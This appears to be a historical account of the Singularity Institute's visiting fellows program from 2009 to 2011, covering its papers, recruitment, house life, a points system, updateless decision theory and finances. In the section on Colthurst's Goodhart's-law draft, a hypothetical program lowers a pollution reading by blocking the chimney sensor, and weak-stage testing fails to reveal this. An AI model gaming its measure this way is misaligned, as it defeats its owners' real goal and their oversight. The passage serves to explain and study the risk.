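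A reader of the abstract asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too, and gave IBM's brain-simulation project as an example. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), Shulman's next paper on the subject, allowed for such a race by modeling several "development teams" that did not have to be governments. The paper probably grew out of the model promised in the 2011 abstract. In that model, the danger depended on the number of competitors, how much luck affected their progress, how much speed they could gain by taking risks, and how strongly they preferred that the first AI be safe.

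Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* refers to the 2009 paper when discussing whether private developers could hide an AI project from their government, which becomes harder as surveillance improves.

### Machine ethics

The remaining two papers were for the Asia-Pacific Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held at the University of Tokyo on 1–2 October. Both are about machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents act morally. "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence", by Shulman and a guest, Henrik Jonsson, is about agents far more capable than people. The Institute lists the second paper as by Shulman and Nick Tarleton, who was probably another guest, but the conference proceedings also list Jonsson.

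*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) replied to researchers who wanted to build artificial agents on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism, which measures consequences by the welfare of everyone affected, is the best-known version. The researchers considered the existence of many versions a serious challenge. To show how serious it was, Shulman and colleagues classified some of the main versions and described many "free variables", points that the basic theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict.

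Consequentialists disagree, for example, about whether to maximize total or average welfare. Imagine one future with 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 8 on some scale, and another with 100 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so a machine that maximized total welfare would choose the second future, while one that maximized the average would choose the first. Consequentialists also disagree about whether to count pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, and about how much weight to give animals. Five questions with two possible answers each produce 32 theories, and a programmer would have to pick one.

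People who call themselves utilitarians live with these gaps because they do not follow the theory alone. Someone whose principles lead to a monstrous conclusion will usually hesitate, and may decide the principles are wrong. A machine built only to carry out the theory would do neither. Shulman and colleagues compared human-level machines of this kind with human supporters of the same explicit principles, and concluded that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments.

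The conclusion fits well with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which also starts from human minds rather than a finished theory. It leaves a large problem open, since psychologists can describe how people judge but can't determine whose judgment a machine should follow when people disagree. The paper takes up three pages of the proceedings, which left little space for an answer. It became the basis of LessWrong's reference entry *Moral divergence*, on how much consequentialists disagree.

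### How much the summer added

The dates make it hard to credit the summer group with most of this work. The July conference came too early for new arrivals to have contributed much to the two papers presented there, and de Blanc had the central idea of his proof by 2007. The Tokyo papers are the most likely to have come out of the summer. Shulman was the first author of both, and his co-authors were known or probable guests. Jonsson was a co-author of two conference papers by October, which suggests that a newcomer could publish quickly by working with someone who already had a topic.

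Newcomers without such a partner seem to have had more trouble. The Institute's list for the year includes no papers by Blume, Kaas or Hay, so they may have finished their papers later or given them up.

The summer's output was modest compared with the academic literature Salamon had hoped to start. Both conferences were on computing and philosophy, where a speaker could reach philosophers more easily than the engineers who might build an AI. Later use of the papers came mostly from Shulman and from people who already shared the Institute's concerns. The work on arms races developed furthest, but Shulman needed four more years and two co-authors to get from the first paper to the 2013 model.

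Salamon evidently thought the approach was worth continuing. In her December call, she asked for more academic papers on the same kinds of questions and offered new fellows two more theoretical subjects, decision theory and "anthropic inference" (reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists to observe anything).

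## How visiting fellows were chosen, 2009–2010

Salamon recruited visiting fellows through two posts on LessWrong, at the start of December 2009 and on 19 May 2010. She sought a much wider range of people than Yudkowsky had sought on his page for seed AI programmers, and she urged readers who doubted themselves to apply.

### What Salamon was looking for

In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, she required fellows to be capable (good at getting things done), to aspire seriously to rationality, and to be passionate about reducing existential risk.

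She then listed fourteen optional strengths. In the spring, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* had put "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" first, but now it was fourth, after management experience, social skills and an interest in forming strong communities. The summer of 2009 may explain the new order, since the people sharing the house had chosen their own jobs and a manager would have been useful. Further down, she listed legal training, web design and a record of running large projects or events.

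The last two items were deliberately vague. One was unusual competence in a field the Institute didn't yet realize it needed. The other was "cognitive diversity", meaning any way an applicant differed from the typical LessWrong reader and so was more likely to notice what the Institute had missed. Such applicants were hard to recruit through a LessWrong post because people unlike the site's readers were less likely to see it.

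By May 2010 Salamon had cut the list to five descriptions, and applicants needed to fit only some of them. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* first listed a person with start-up experience or some other "instigator", who could walk into an unstructured environment and create useful projects for themselves and others. Salamon also wanted people who could build a community, and people looking for a long-term career that might reduce existential risk. Mathematical ability was again fourth, and this time she mentioned "a tendency to win math competitions". Applicants could offer a background in AI, probability or a related subject instead.

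| | December 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| First strength on the list | Management experience | Start-up experience or a talent for starting projects |
| Mathematics | Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy | Analytic intelligence, success in competitions, or a relevant background |
| What to send | Reasons for interest, skills with evidence, and project ideas if any | A résumé and a few sentences on why |
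| What the Institute paid | Room and board, and airfare if needed | Room, board and flights |
| Length of stay | Not stated | A week to three months |

Rationality was the hardest of the three requirements to check. In the comments on the December call, Yudkowsky assured Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor interested in decision theory, that he was more rational than the vast majority of people he disagreed with. Another commenter asked for the "robust rationality test" that would justify this comparison. Nobody provided one, and Salamon had no such test for applicants.

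She best explained what she meant by rationality in a reply to an 18-year-old high school dropout who had asked which skills to develop. The first ability she named was weighing evidence fairly in confusing cases, even under strong emotion. The second was taking the resulting conclusions seriously enough to feel and act on them. She warned that the second was dangerous without the first, because a poor thinker who acts on abstract conclusions can easily make things worse. Blume had shown the second ability when he left his physics program, but whether he had also shown the first depends on how good her argument was.

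She also suggested that the teenager study mathematics, physics, programming or possibly analytic philosophy, which teach useful habits of thought. She said programming might be the most useful because it also earns money. She recommended exercising regularly, learning to keep track of details, and practicing everything from tutoring and sales to making friends. But she told the teenager not to rely on any of this advice and to email her about their own strengths and situation. In her experience, people made much better decisions about how to reduce existential risk when they talked them over with others.

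### The terms

The Institute paid for fellows' travel, food and lodging but paid them no wages. A student with a free summer might give up only a summer job, while an experienced manager would have to give up a salary and might have a mortgage and a family. The terms therefore favored students and people between jobs, however Salamon ordered her list. Being able to stay for only a week helped a little, since an employee could use vacation time, as the Swedish developer had done in 2009.

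Salamon also presented the program as a chance to learn and grow. She wrote in December that working with the group had transformed her world and that "it felt like I was learning to think". In May she reported that many fellows had learned and grown more there than at any other time in their lives. A summer 2009 participant agreed in the comments, saying they had come away understanding the field of existential risk and AI "rather than just guessing". Fellows who came in the summer of 2010 would also help at that year's Singularity Summit, on 14 and 15 August.

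The Institute also had a separate volunteer program, through which applicants whom Salamon turned down could still help. In *MIRI Call for Volunteers*, a 2010 post, it invited past and present fellowship applicants to join, as well as people who could not leave work or school. Volunteers could proofread publications, make videos, write for the Institute's blog or organize monthly dinner parties to attract new supporters.

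### Why she invited doubtful applicants

Salamon urged readers to apply even if they doubted they were good enough, and to let the Institute be the one to say no. She wrote that an extra application took little effort to look at, while losing a capable applicant was a serious loss.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose it takes a quarter of an hour to read an application, and a good fellow does 12 weeks of useful work at 40 hours a week, or 480 hours in all. Then

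480 ÷ 0.25 = 1,920,

so the reading pays for itself if just one in 1,920 of the extra applicants turns out to be a good fellow. Even if an hour of Salamon's time was worth ten hours of a fellow's, one in 192 would be enough.

The calculation covers only the time spent reading applications. Accepting the wrong person wastes much more than a quarter of an hour, because a guest needs food, a bed and attention from the staff, and may take a place that someone else could have used. Inviting more doubtful applicants makes sense only if the Institute can tell the good ones from the rest. Salamon first asked for a short email and a résumé. She wrote that the Institute might then ask for "more application components", which she did not specify. A one-week stay could also have served as a short trial, although she did not present it that way.

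She also asked people to write if they were interested in a later date or a different role. One reader replied under the May call that they had applied earlier in the year, were too busy over the summer, and expected to be at the house in September or October.

At least eight people commented under the May call that they had sent an email, and two more did so for the following year. Readers upvoted these comments. One reader took the upvotes as the site's way of encouraging people to apply "just in case". Another pointed out that people online tend to comment only when they disagree, so seeing others apply corrected a false impression. A third had thought an upvote meant that the Institute could use that particular person, and was no longer sure what their own votes meant.

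### Replies and decisions

Soon after the December call, Salamon said that 19 people had emailed her in response. She expected to send a first reply within about one to three days. She found one of the 19 emails in her Institute account's spam filter, and only because the sender had asked publicly whether it had arrived. The sender, who had spent a good deal of time on the email and overcome some diffidence to write it, was the kind of applicant Salamon was trying to reach.

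Others waited longer. Someone who wrote on 10 January 2010 still had no answer when they asked under the post. In May, several applicants wondered whether anyone had heard back, and one asked for at least confirmation that the email had arrived and a decision date. Another commenter told them to be patient because Salamon was very busy and had received a lot of email. A doctoral student in pure mathematics also complained on LessWrong that the Institute had not answered their emails about the program. Someone replied that the Institute's spam filters seemed overactive and that the student should try again.

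The delays weaken the argument that an extra application takes little time to handle. Reading nineteen emails at fifteen minutes each takes less than five hours, but Salamon also had to correspond with the promising applicants, choose among them and coordinate their visits, on top of her other work. Although a confident applicant who hears nothing will probably write again, a less confident one may assume they were rejected, and the Institute would still lose them.

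Salamon was the first contact for both calls. The SL4 mailing list copy of the December post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, directs applicants to her address, but a later edit of the LessWrong version directs them to Jasen Murray, who became the program's manager. She was still taking applications in May 2010, so the edit probably came later. According to notes from a February 2011 interview published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Murray was then running the program, mostly as a way to bring in interesting people. This was a looser aim than the projects and career plans in Salamon's calls.

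It is unclear who else had a say in the final decisions. Yudkowsky apparently did not. One fellow who stayed for two weeks later wrote that Yudkowsky was not involved in the program and probably did not know the fellow had been there.

We found no acceptance rate for either call. The 19 emails are only an early count for the first call, and we don't know how many of the senders Salamon accepted. So we can't tell whether she rejected most applicants or hardly any.

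### The dispute over where to recruit

A critic in the December discussion objected that the Institute wanted to build a Friendly AI but spent much of its time discussing the risks and benefits of one. The critic also asked why, if the Institute was serious, it drew on the amateurs of LessWrong instead of people at Google, Intel or DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

Yudkowsky answered that he was looking for olympiad-level talent for a small Friendly AI team and could not advertise for the skills it needed, which explains why he would not simply hire experienced engineers. He expected the theory to be the hard part, and wrote in the same discussion that AI "is not a coding problem", so a long career in software would not have impressed him much.

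His answer did not explain the fellows program, because Salamon was not recruiting for that team. The projects in her December call included popular writing, improving LessWrong's wiki, publicizing the forecasting website and research on "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Few of these required the skills of an Intel engineer. LessWrong was also a sensible place to find people interested in the more theoretical subjects. Dai remarked that for years he had found hardly anyone to talk to about decision theory and anthropic reasoning, but that both were now comparatively popular because people on LessWrong connected them with existential risk.

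But the critic had a point about experience. Salamon's first wish in December was for someone who had held a responsible position in a large organization. Google had plenty of such people, but they would have had to give up their salaries for a shared house and free meals. It was much easier for the Institute to recruit enthusiastic amateurs than managers on those terms.

Some people in the community discussed how to reach stronger candidates. One suggested sending a speaker to the camps where countries train their olympiad teams, since the students would easily grasp the problem from a half-hour talk. The same person thought Google would be harder, because its culture was somewhat insular and its staff heard so much hype that many would stop listening to anything too futuristic. Someone from the Institute replied that a former student's recommendation would make it easier to get invited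 to a camp, and that the Institute knew alumni of the American mathematics and computing camps.

The question of whether olympiad winners were the right people came up again in May, when a reader who had taught mathematics and scientific thinking to high school students doubted that they were. In their experience, students who were good at competitions but not much else often tackled only problems they were confident of solving, and struggled when a problem was too far from the kind they knew. This is a serious worry for Friendly AI research, because someone has already chosen a competition problem and knows that it has a solution, while much of the Institute's work consisted of finding a precise question.

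The objection is a weaker argument against using competition results to identify candidates. The teacher was describing students with no other strengths, and allowed for exceptions. Many young applicants had no publications or long work history, so medals were one of the few ways to compare their ability. Yudkowsky had said only that mentioning the International Mathematical Olympiad would help get his attention, and Salamon listed competitions as one of several possible signs of ability.

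Salamon defended her standard by pointing to what the Institute would lose by missing someone good, while Yudkowsky put the difference between their standards down partly to himself. He wrote that Salamon and "in general the Vassarian lineage", meaning people who worked in Vassar's style, were "more effective cooperators than I am". He could work with far fewer people than they could. On this view, both could be right if Salamon accepted a reliable organizer whom Yudkowsky would turn down as useless to him. The standards conflicted only if readers took his to be the whole Institute's, as many had.

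Yudkowsky continued to look elsewhere for his team. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from early 2011, he planned to attend that year's conference on artificial general intelligence at Google, hoping to make connections that would eventually help him build the team.

By 2012 the Institute's own recruiting was much closer to his standard. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* explained that the Institute was looking for young people in mathematics and computer science because work on Friendly AI and decision theory required new mathematics. The Institute considered them more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers and better at inventing mathematics than older researchers. One of its tools for reaching them was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online in installments.

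In *Mathematicians and mathletes*, the Institute asked top olympiad scorers, winners of the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, and successful academics for strategic advice, including on how to recruit young mathematicians. One reader wondered why the world's best differential topologist would know the answer. Another, who had been a reserve for the Australian olympiad team, asked whether that was enough for an invitation.

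## Life and work in the Santa Clara house, 2010

Kaj Sotala moved into the Santa Clara house in early April 2010 and kept a diary of his stay on his blog, xuenay. About six weeks later he interviewed Mike Blume, who had been there since the previous summer. The interview is the best description of how the house worked. Thomas Colthurst, who stayed for a month that summer, and the LessWrong user komponisto, who stayed for two weeks, also wrote about their visits. All four mostly enjoyed themselves, but they spent their time very differently.

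### Daily life

The fellows shopped, cooked and ate together. Blume liked being able to feed ten people with a pot of food, and not having to think about dinner when somebody else cooked. He found the shopping trips daunting, and people sometimes left a mess or didn't wash the dishes, but he preferred the house to living alone. People talked at all hours, and someone could usually suggest where to start on whatever a fellow wanted to learn. The fellows also had the library that Blume had begun to catalog the previous winter.

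The residents sometimes opened the house to other LessWrong readers. In *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12*, they invited people to meet the new fellows on the evening of 12 June. The gathering was informal and open to anyone interested, and residents offered to pick people up from the nearest train station.

Dropping in became harder after the program left Santa Clara. Around the end of 2010, a traveler asked in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* where the house had moved and whether random visitors were welcome. Someone replied "nice try unfriendly AI," joking that the traveler was a hostile AI.

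### Blume looks for a role

Blume told Sotala that he had always had trouble with organization and self-discipline, and had spent the past year working on both with help from Anna Salamon and Rolf Nelson. He had also been trying to find out where he could contribute most. After giving up on writing papers, he had taken over the computers. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where the group could discuss its projects, and a virtual private network so that people working elsewhere could connect to it. Once these were running, little work remained besides maintenance. By May he was handing some of the work to Louie Helm, who became the Institute's director of development the following year.

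Blume then decided to earn money. To get experience, he was interning with Nelson, who was building a startup called Honest AI. They worked on laptops in the sunroom. Nelson wrote software to search the web for reviews of popular science books, and Blume designed the pages that would show readers excerpts from the reviews. Amazon also quoted newspaper reviews, but only favorable ones, according to Blume. Honest AI was meant to show the most persuasive reviews on both sides, so that a reader would find out if a respected science writer thought a book's main claim was wrong.

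Blume hoped that this experience would lead to a steady job as a software developer, which he thought could pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns. With two interns, the Institute would gain if each did more than half as much useful work as Blume would have done by staying, and with three, if each did more than a third. The interns would not have needed to do much to meet this standard, since Blume had run out of things to do at the house except maintenance.

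The plan made sense only if the program was short of money. If it was short of good applicants, bedrooms or people with time to guide newcomers, Blume's donations would have done less good. Salamon had plenty of interested applicants that spring but was slow to answer them, which suggests her time was at least as scarce as money.

### Sotala and Yudkowsky's book

Sotala's diary covered events in the house, his own life, and what he wanted to do after the program. He posted a link to it under Salamon's May call for fellows so that applicants could see what a stay was like. One reader commented that the interview with Blume had made life in the house easier to imagine and had left them enthusiastic. Another expected that they might soon be a fellow. Sotala may have held back some complaints because he was the Institute's guest and his readers included future guests, but he did write openly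 about his doubts and difficulties.

Sotala also helped Yudkowsky, who was trying to turn the Sequences, his essays on rationality, into a publishable book. Yudkowsky had received constant feedback from readers on his blog, and without it he was writing very slowly. One Monday he came to the house to find out whether it would help to have people watch him write and comment as he went. He got some writing done and asked Sotala to come to his place on Wednesday, though Sotala was not entirely sure why Yudkowsky had picked him. With Sotala there, Yudkowsky broke his daily word-count record for the book. Sotala went back on Friday and agreed to come again the following Monday and Tuesday.

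Working beside Sotala seems to have helped Yudkowsky write faster, at least for those few days, but he did not finish the book. According to Open Philanthropy's interview notes, he was working on two rationality books in February 2011. He later suspected that his best writing energy had gone into the first 63 chapters of his Harry Potter novel, which he wrote in his time off from the book. The Institute briefly hired two other writers to complete the drafts, also without success. In 2015 it published an ebook, *Rationality*, consisting mainly of 333 of Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, edited and reordered. The ebook therefore probably contains little of what he wrote beside Sotala.

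Yudkowsky otherwise had little to do with the fellows or with running their program. Komponisto's list of the well-known LessWrong contributors they had met did not include him. His limited involvement may have surprised some fellows, since his essays had drawn many of them to the Institute, but he did not run the rest of the Institute either. In 2012 he wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run it, and had hoped others would do so while he worked on Friendly AI and the Sequences.

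### Colthurst and Goodhart's law

Colthurst described the Institute as a "startup think-tank" with little money and few permanent staff. For much of his month he did whatever needed doing that week, day or hour. He taught someone to program in C, proofread other people's writing, and helped with a National Science Foundation grant application. He also helped prepare for the Singularity Summit in August. He told friends who asked that he had enjoyed it all, and his only complaint was about the sourdough bread.

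Colthurst, who considered himself mostly an outsider to AI, also came to see the importance of AIXI, the model of an ideal agent to which de Blanc's theorem applies. He now thought it as big an advance as minimum description length, the principle that the best theory of some data is the one with the shortest description of the theory and the data together. He also changed his mind about climate models. Even extreme global warming would very probably take more than a century to kill everyone, but the models suggested that a small nuclear war, for example between India and Pakistan, was likely to stop agriculture worldwide for more than a decade. He would have trusted this result more if the programs had been open source and better written.

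For his own research, he wrote a rough draft of a paper, part philosophy and part computer science, that applied Goodhart's law to AI. The law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in the 1970s while writing about British monetary policy.

Colthurst used inflation and unemployment as an example. Suppose a central bank notices that unemployment has been low in years when prices rose quickly, so it lets prices rise faster to create jobs. Companies may hire more people at first, because they can charge more while wages stay the same. Once workers expect the higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and the companies no longer have a reason to hire. The pattern in the old data depended on the inflation being a surprise. Colthurst wrote that the correlation would break down as soon as the bank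 tried to use it. That is too strong, since the policy can work until people expect the inflation.

In the draft, he argued that AIs have to deal with a variant of the law, and that it matters more as they grow more powerful. A simple case with invented numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose a company asks a program to reduce pollution from a factory, and the program judges each plan by the reading it expects from a sensor on the chimney. Nearly all plans that lower the reading also lower the pollution. But one plan in 10,000 lowers the reading to zero by blocking the sensor. If the program considers n plans at random, the chance that it finds at least one of these is

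1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

A weak program that looks at ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that blocks the sensor, so the sensor is a good enough guide. A stronger program that looks at 100,000 plans has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one, and will choose it because no plan that leaves the sensor unblocked gives such a low reading.

The pattern fails because a thorough search selects the rare cases in which the measurement does not match the goal. Nobody in this example reacts to the program as workers react to a central bank. Testing the program while it is weak will not reveal the problem, because a weak program will hardly ever find such a case.

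A more capable program would probably understand better that its owners wanted clean air, but this helps only if the program is built to pursue what they wanted. A program built to lower the sensor reading can understand its owners perfectly well and still block the sensor. De Blanc had worried about something similar when he questioned his own assumption that an agent cares only about its perceptions. People could also check the plan before the program carries it out, which works if they can recognize a bad one.

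### Two weeks for komponisto

Another LessWrong user asked komponisto what they had got out of visiting, or whether it was "all secret and mysterious". Komponisto replied soon after the visit that the most visible results were a LessWrong post and an entry for the site's wiki. People at the house regarded writing for LessWrong as a good use of time, and komponisto found that this made it easier to write for the site.

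They compared the rest of the stay to a two-week LessWrong meetup. They did rationality exercises, had frequent and stimulating conversations, and changed some of their beliefs about AI and existential risk. They also met people they had known only from the site, including Salamon, Sotala, Blume, Nick Tarleton and Alicorn, a prolific contributor who also went by her username at the house. Sotala had written that Vassar was interesting to be around because he had an opinion about everything, and komponisto agreed.

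Komponisto planned to become as successful as possible in the fields they most enjoyed and give some of their earnings to reducing existential risk, rather than work for the Institute. They now considered themselves "in the network", which would make it easier to help in other ways if the chance arose. Two weeks may have been enough for this plan, because they could keep up the contacts from home.

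### The points system

None of the four described much supervision. Sotala said people were basically free to do whatever they wanted, and that some fellows, including him, had found this hard to adapt to, though he had since come to prefer it. When Sotala asked Blume about it, Blume was unsure what to say, because his work with Nelson had been more structured.

Around mid-May, the fellows began to use a points system. They still chose their own projects, but the points were a rough guide to which ones would be most valuable. Blume thought this was "pretty nifty", though he had not used it himself.

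In 2012, during an argument about how well the Institute had been run, a former participant remembered the points system as "all about getting karma on LW or writing conference papers". Karma is the score LessWrong users receive when others vote for their posts and comments. Fellows could also earn points for cleaning the house or giving people rides, but not for other administrative work, finding and making improvements to the Institute, or taking on a management role. Neither Blume nor the former participant mentioned how many points each activity was worth or whether a high score earned a fellow anything.

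These were sensible things to reward. Salamon had wanted academic papers since the spring of 2009, and acceptance by a conference is an outside judgment of a paper's quality. Karma gives feedback much faster, which matters to someone staying only a few weeks. The points for cleaning dealt with an ordinary problem of shared houses. In a group of ten, someone who leaves a dirty pot avoids all the work of washing it but puts up with only a tenth of the mess.

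But the system was open to the problem Colthurst wrote about. Karma measures what LessWrong readers like, which is only loosely related to reducing existential risk. On 14 June, two days after the meetup at the house, Sotala published a post about how to have interesting conversations. It has a score of 70 (in the links under *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12*), while Salamon's May call for new fellows has 38 (in the links under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*). Sotala's post may well have been useful, but a fellow who wanted karma would have learned from its score to write about conversation. Papers have a similar weakness as a measure, since a fellow can finish one sooner on an easy topic than on an important one.

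The larger problem was that some of the work the Institute needed earned no points. Under the rules as the critic remembered them, Colthurst would have received no points for the grant application, the proofreading or the work on the Summit, and probably none for the programming lessons. His draft would have counted only if he had turned it into a conference paper. Blume's computer network and the days Sotala spent helping Yudkowsky do not seem to fit any of the categories either. With so few staff, the Institute relied on its guests for many of these tasks.

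How much harm this did depends on how seriously people took their scores. The fellows worked unpaid because they cared about the cause, or at least enjoyed the company, and someone who thought a job worth doing could ignore the points, as Blume evidently did. The system would have mattered more to newcomers who did not know what to work on, and they were also the least able to tell when the points were misleading.

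### A university, a community or a source of managers

According to Blume, Vassar compared the house to a university, and Blume thought this was about right. He thought the main purpose was to make people more capable, more rational, and aware that existential risk is a very hard problem.

He also thought every strategy he knew of involved handing the problem to someone else. Yudkowsky wanted to hand it to an AI that would be smarter than people. The other possibility was a large, connected group of capable people who would keep working on it and think of solutions nobody had found. Blume believed that one of the program's main goals was, and should be, to "seed that community".

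A community has one clear advantage over an AI here because its founders do not have to get everything right at the start. Members can notice mistakes and change course. The plan's weakness is that a group can keep recruiting and training people without anyone solving the problem. Blume thought the program was mostly doing well at building the community, but he wanted it to get better at passing on knowledge and at helping people become organized and productive. He had been working on the second problem himself for a year.

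The comparison with a university fits what the visitors learned. Colthurst and komponisto went home with new beliefs about specific subjects, mostly picked up from the people around them. But the house had very little of a university's structure of courses, deadlines and supervisors. This probably mattered less to Colthurst and komponisto, who stayed briefly and had odd jobs or writing to do. It was harder for people who stayed for months and had to invent their own projects. Blume made his clearest progress while working for Nelson, who gave him a definite job.

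Salamon knew that management was a weak point. A person who had watched her run the program remembered that she read beginners' books on management and personal productivity, practiced what was in them, and asked people she knew for advice. Jasen Murray, who took over from her, studied similar things with more attention to emotional self-awareness. People at the Institute also tried several times to write a strategy, spending between 400 and 1,800 hours on it in total. They abandoned each attempt because it was taking too long, so new fellows had no document explaining which projects mattered most. Those involved came to share a sense of how different projects might affect one another, but it was hard to explain to anyone else.

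Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, also thought the Institute had done very little direct management of staff and projects before then. He wrote this while defending his own changes, and he had not been in Santa Clara, but his account matches Sotala's report from inside the house.

The person who remembered Salamon's reading thought the program was also meant to teach fellows the Institute's ideas and then move them into useful roles. Some might eventually replace the Institute's managers, who knew that other people could do their jobs better. The participant who criticized the points system had never heard of this aim and suspected that the other person had invented it in hindsight. The critic found it odd that the Institute would give no points for managing anything if it wanted new managers. The critic had also offered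 to help run the Institute, but was told they were "too competent" for that and should start another business.

Salamon's calls for applicants put management and start-up experience first, which is evidence to the contrary. She, at least, was looking for people who could run things, even if the scoring system gave them no reason to do so.

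## The move to Berkeley and the end of the fellows program, 2010–2011

On 9 November 2010, Jasen Murray announced in *Bye Bye Benton* that the Institute was moving the visiting fellows program from Santa Clara to a larger and more permanent place in Berkeley. Nothing was final yet, but November would be the last month in the Santa Clara house either way, and he invited LessWrong readers to a farewell party there on the 13th.

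According to a reply under *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, the fellows were living in temporary quarters around the end of 2010, and visitors had to make arrangements with Murray. By June 2011 the Institute had found a permanent place and was renting the ground floor and a top-floor apartment of a new three-story building on Shattuck Avenue. The fellowships had ended in March, so the fellows may never have used it.

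Most of what we know about the program's last months comes from Holden Karnofsky's interview with Murray in February 2011. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had asked Michael Vassar whom he should meet, and Vassar sent him to Murray. After Karnofsky published his notes, someone at the Institute complained that Murray's answers did not represent its positions well. Karnofsky replied that Murray, Vassar and Amy Willey, by then the chief operating officer, had all sent him corrections. Murray ran the program and was in a good position to describe it, but the financial figures are less reliable, and Karnofsky presented them as rough estimates.

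### What the last fellows worked on

The fellows were working on "modeling friendliness", which probably meant describing mathematically what it would take for an AI to have good goals. They were also thinking about the Fermi paradox. Many stars in our galaxy are much older than the Sun, so other civilizations should have had time to spread across it, yet astronomers see no sign of any. Perhaps life hardly ever begins, in which case humanity is already past the hardest step. But if civilizations are common and usually destroy themselves, humanity's chances of colonizing the stars are poor. In a comment on the notes, Murray added ways of increasing human intelligence and "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory" to the list of subjects.

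Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow in 2009, was now a research fellow. He and Steve Rayhawk had been surveying research on artificial general intelligence and were preparing demonstrations for that summer's conference at Google.

The program had helped less with writing papers than the Institute had hoped. In a 2010 fundraising drive, the Institute had listed papers that donors could fund, and it expected visiting fellows to help write them. Carl Shulman later wrote that the Institute had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress this way. Versions of many of the papers appeared after long delays. An outside author agreed to write one but never delivered it.

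### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. The same year, Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the site, described counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that best shows how the theory works.

A being called Omega, which is very good at predicting what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega truthfully explains all this and tells you the coin landed tails. Should you pay?

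Most decision theories evaluate your choices based on what you now know. You know the coin landed tails, so paying would cost you $100 and you won't get the $10,000 either way. Under these theories, you should refuse.

Updateless decision theory asks instead which policy looked best before you learned how the coin had landed, and then has you follow that policy. The expected value of a policy of paying is

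0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950.

The policy of refusing is worth $0, because Omega foresees the refusal and pays nothing after heads. An updateless agent therefore hands over the $100. Someone who always paid would expect to gain $495,000 over 100 such games.

Omega does not have to be nearly perfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, whichever policy you have. Paying is then worth 0.5 × ($10,000p − $100). Refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000(1 − p), because Omega sometimes wrongly takes you for a payer. Paying is the better policy whenever

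10,000p − 100 > 10,000(1 − p), or p > 0.505.

A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, because the prize is 100 times the payment.

An updateless agent does use evidence, though the name can suggest otherwise. Its policy can prescribe one action after tails and another after heads, but it still cares about the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

That is also the main objection to the theory. After tails, you know that the world in which you would win $10,000 isn't real, and it seems perverse to give up real money for its sake. Defenders reply that anyone who heard about the game before the toss would want to be the kind of person who pays. An AI that reasons in the usual way but can rewrite itself could act on that wish. If it heard about the game in advance, it would change its code so that it would pay after tails. An updateless AI would not need to change, because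 its later choice would already match its plan. This was relevant to a question the Institute described to Karnofsky as one of its main ones: how to build something that can keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant goal.

The reply does not cover the case where Omega tossed the coin before anyone switched the AI on, and the AI hears about the game only together with the result. The AI then never has a chance to commit itself in advance. An ordinary AI would refuse to pay and have no reason to rewrite itself, while an updateless one would pay. Someone can therefore accept that an AI should keep to plans it would have wanted to make, and still reject the full theory.

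Formalizing the theory was also hard because, to compare policies, the agent has to work out what would happen if its program produced a different output. A program without random steps has only one possible output for a given input, so this is a little like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Omega could also replace the coin with the millionth digit of pi and pay out if it is odd. The agent could calculate the digit but would have to choose its policy as if it could not, and the theory does not specify how much mathematics the agent should treat as unknown.

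### What the program cost

In late 2009 the Institute estimated the cost at about $1,000 per visiting fellow per month. Food and lodging came to slightly less than that, and the rest allowed for international flights. Borderline applicants might improve their chances by covering some of the costs, but this was no guarantee, because space and the staff's attention were also limited. People who paid their own way could almost certainly visit for up to a week.

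By February 2011 the whole program cost about $15,000 a month. The notes are inconsistent about stipends. According to one line, every fellow received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, but according to the next, only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray did. The second version is more specific, fits the Institute's usual terms, and implies a plausible number of people. Three stipends cost $4,500, which leaves $10,500 for living costs and travel, enough for ten or eleven people at the 2009 rate. If everyone had received a stipend, $15,000 would have paid for only six.

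Most of the fellows worked unpaid, but they were still a large expense. At $15,000 a month, they would have cost $180,000 over a full year, or 36% of the roughly $500,000 that the Institute told Karnofsky it spent annually. The four full-time salaries in the notes totaled about $226,000: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, around $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Salamon.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from the Institute's tax filings, makes it possible to check the totals.

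| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 |
| Income from programs | $158,891 | $282,134 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 |
| Total expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 |
| Surplus or deficit | $270,229 | −$9,388 |

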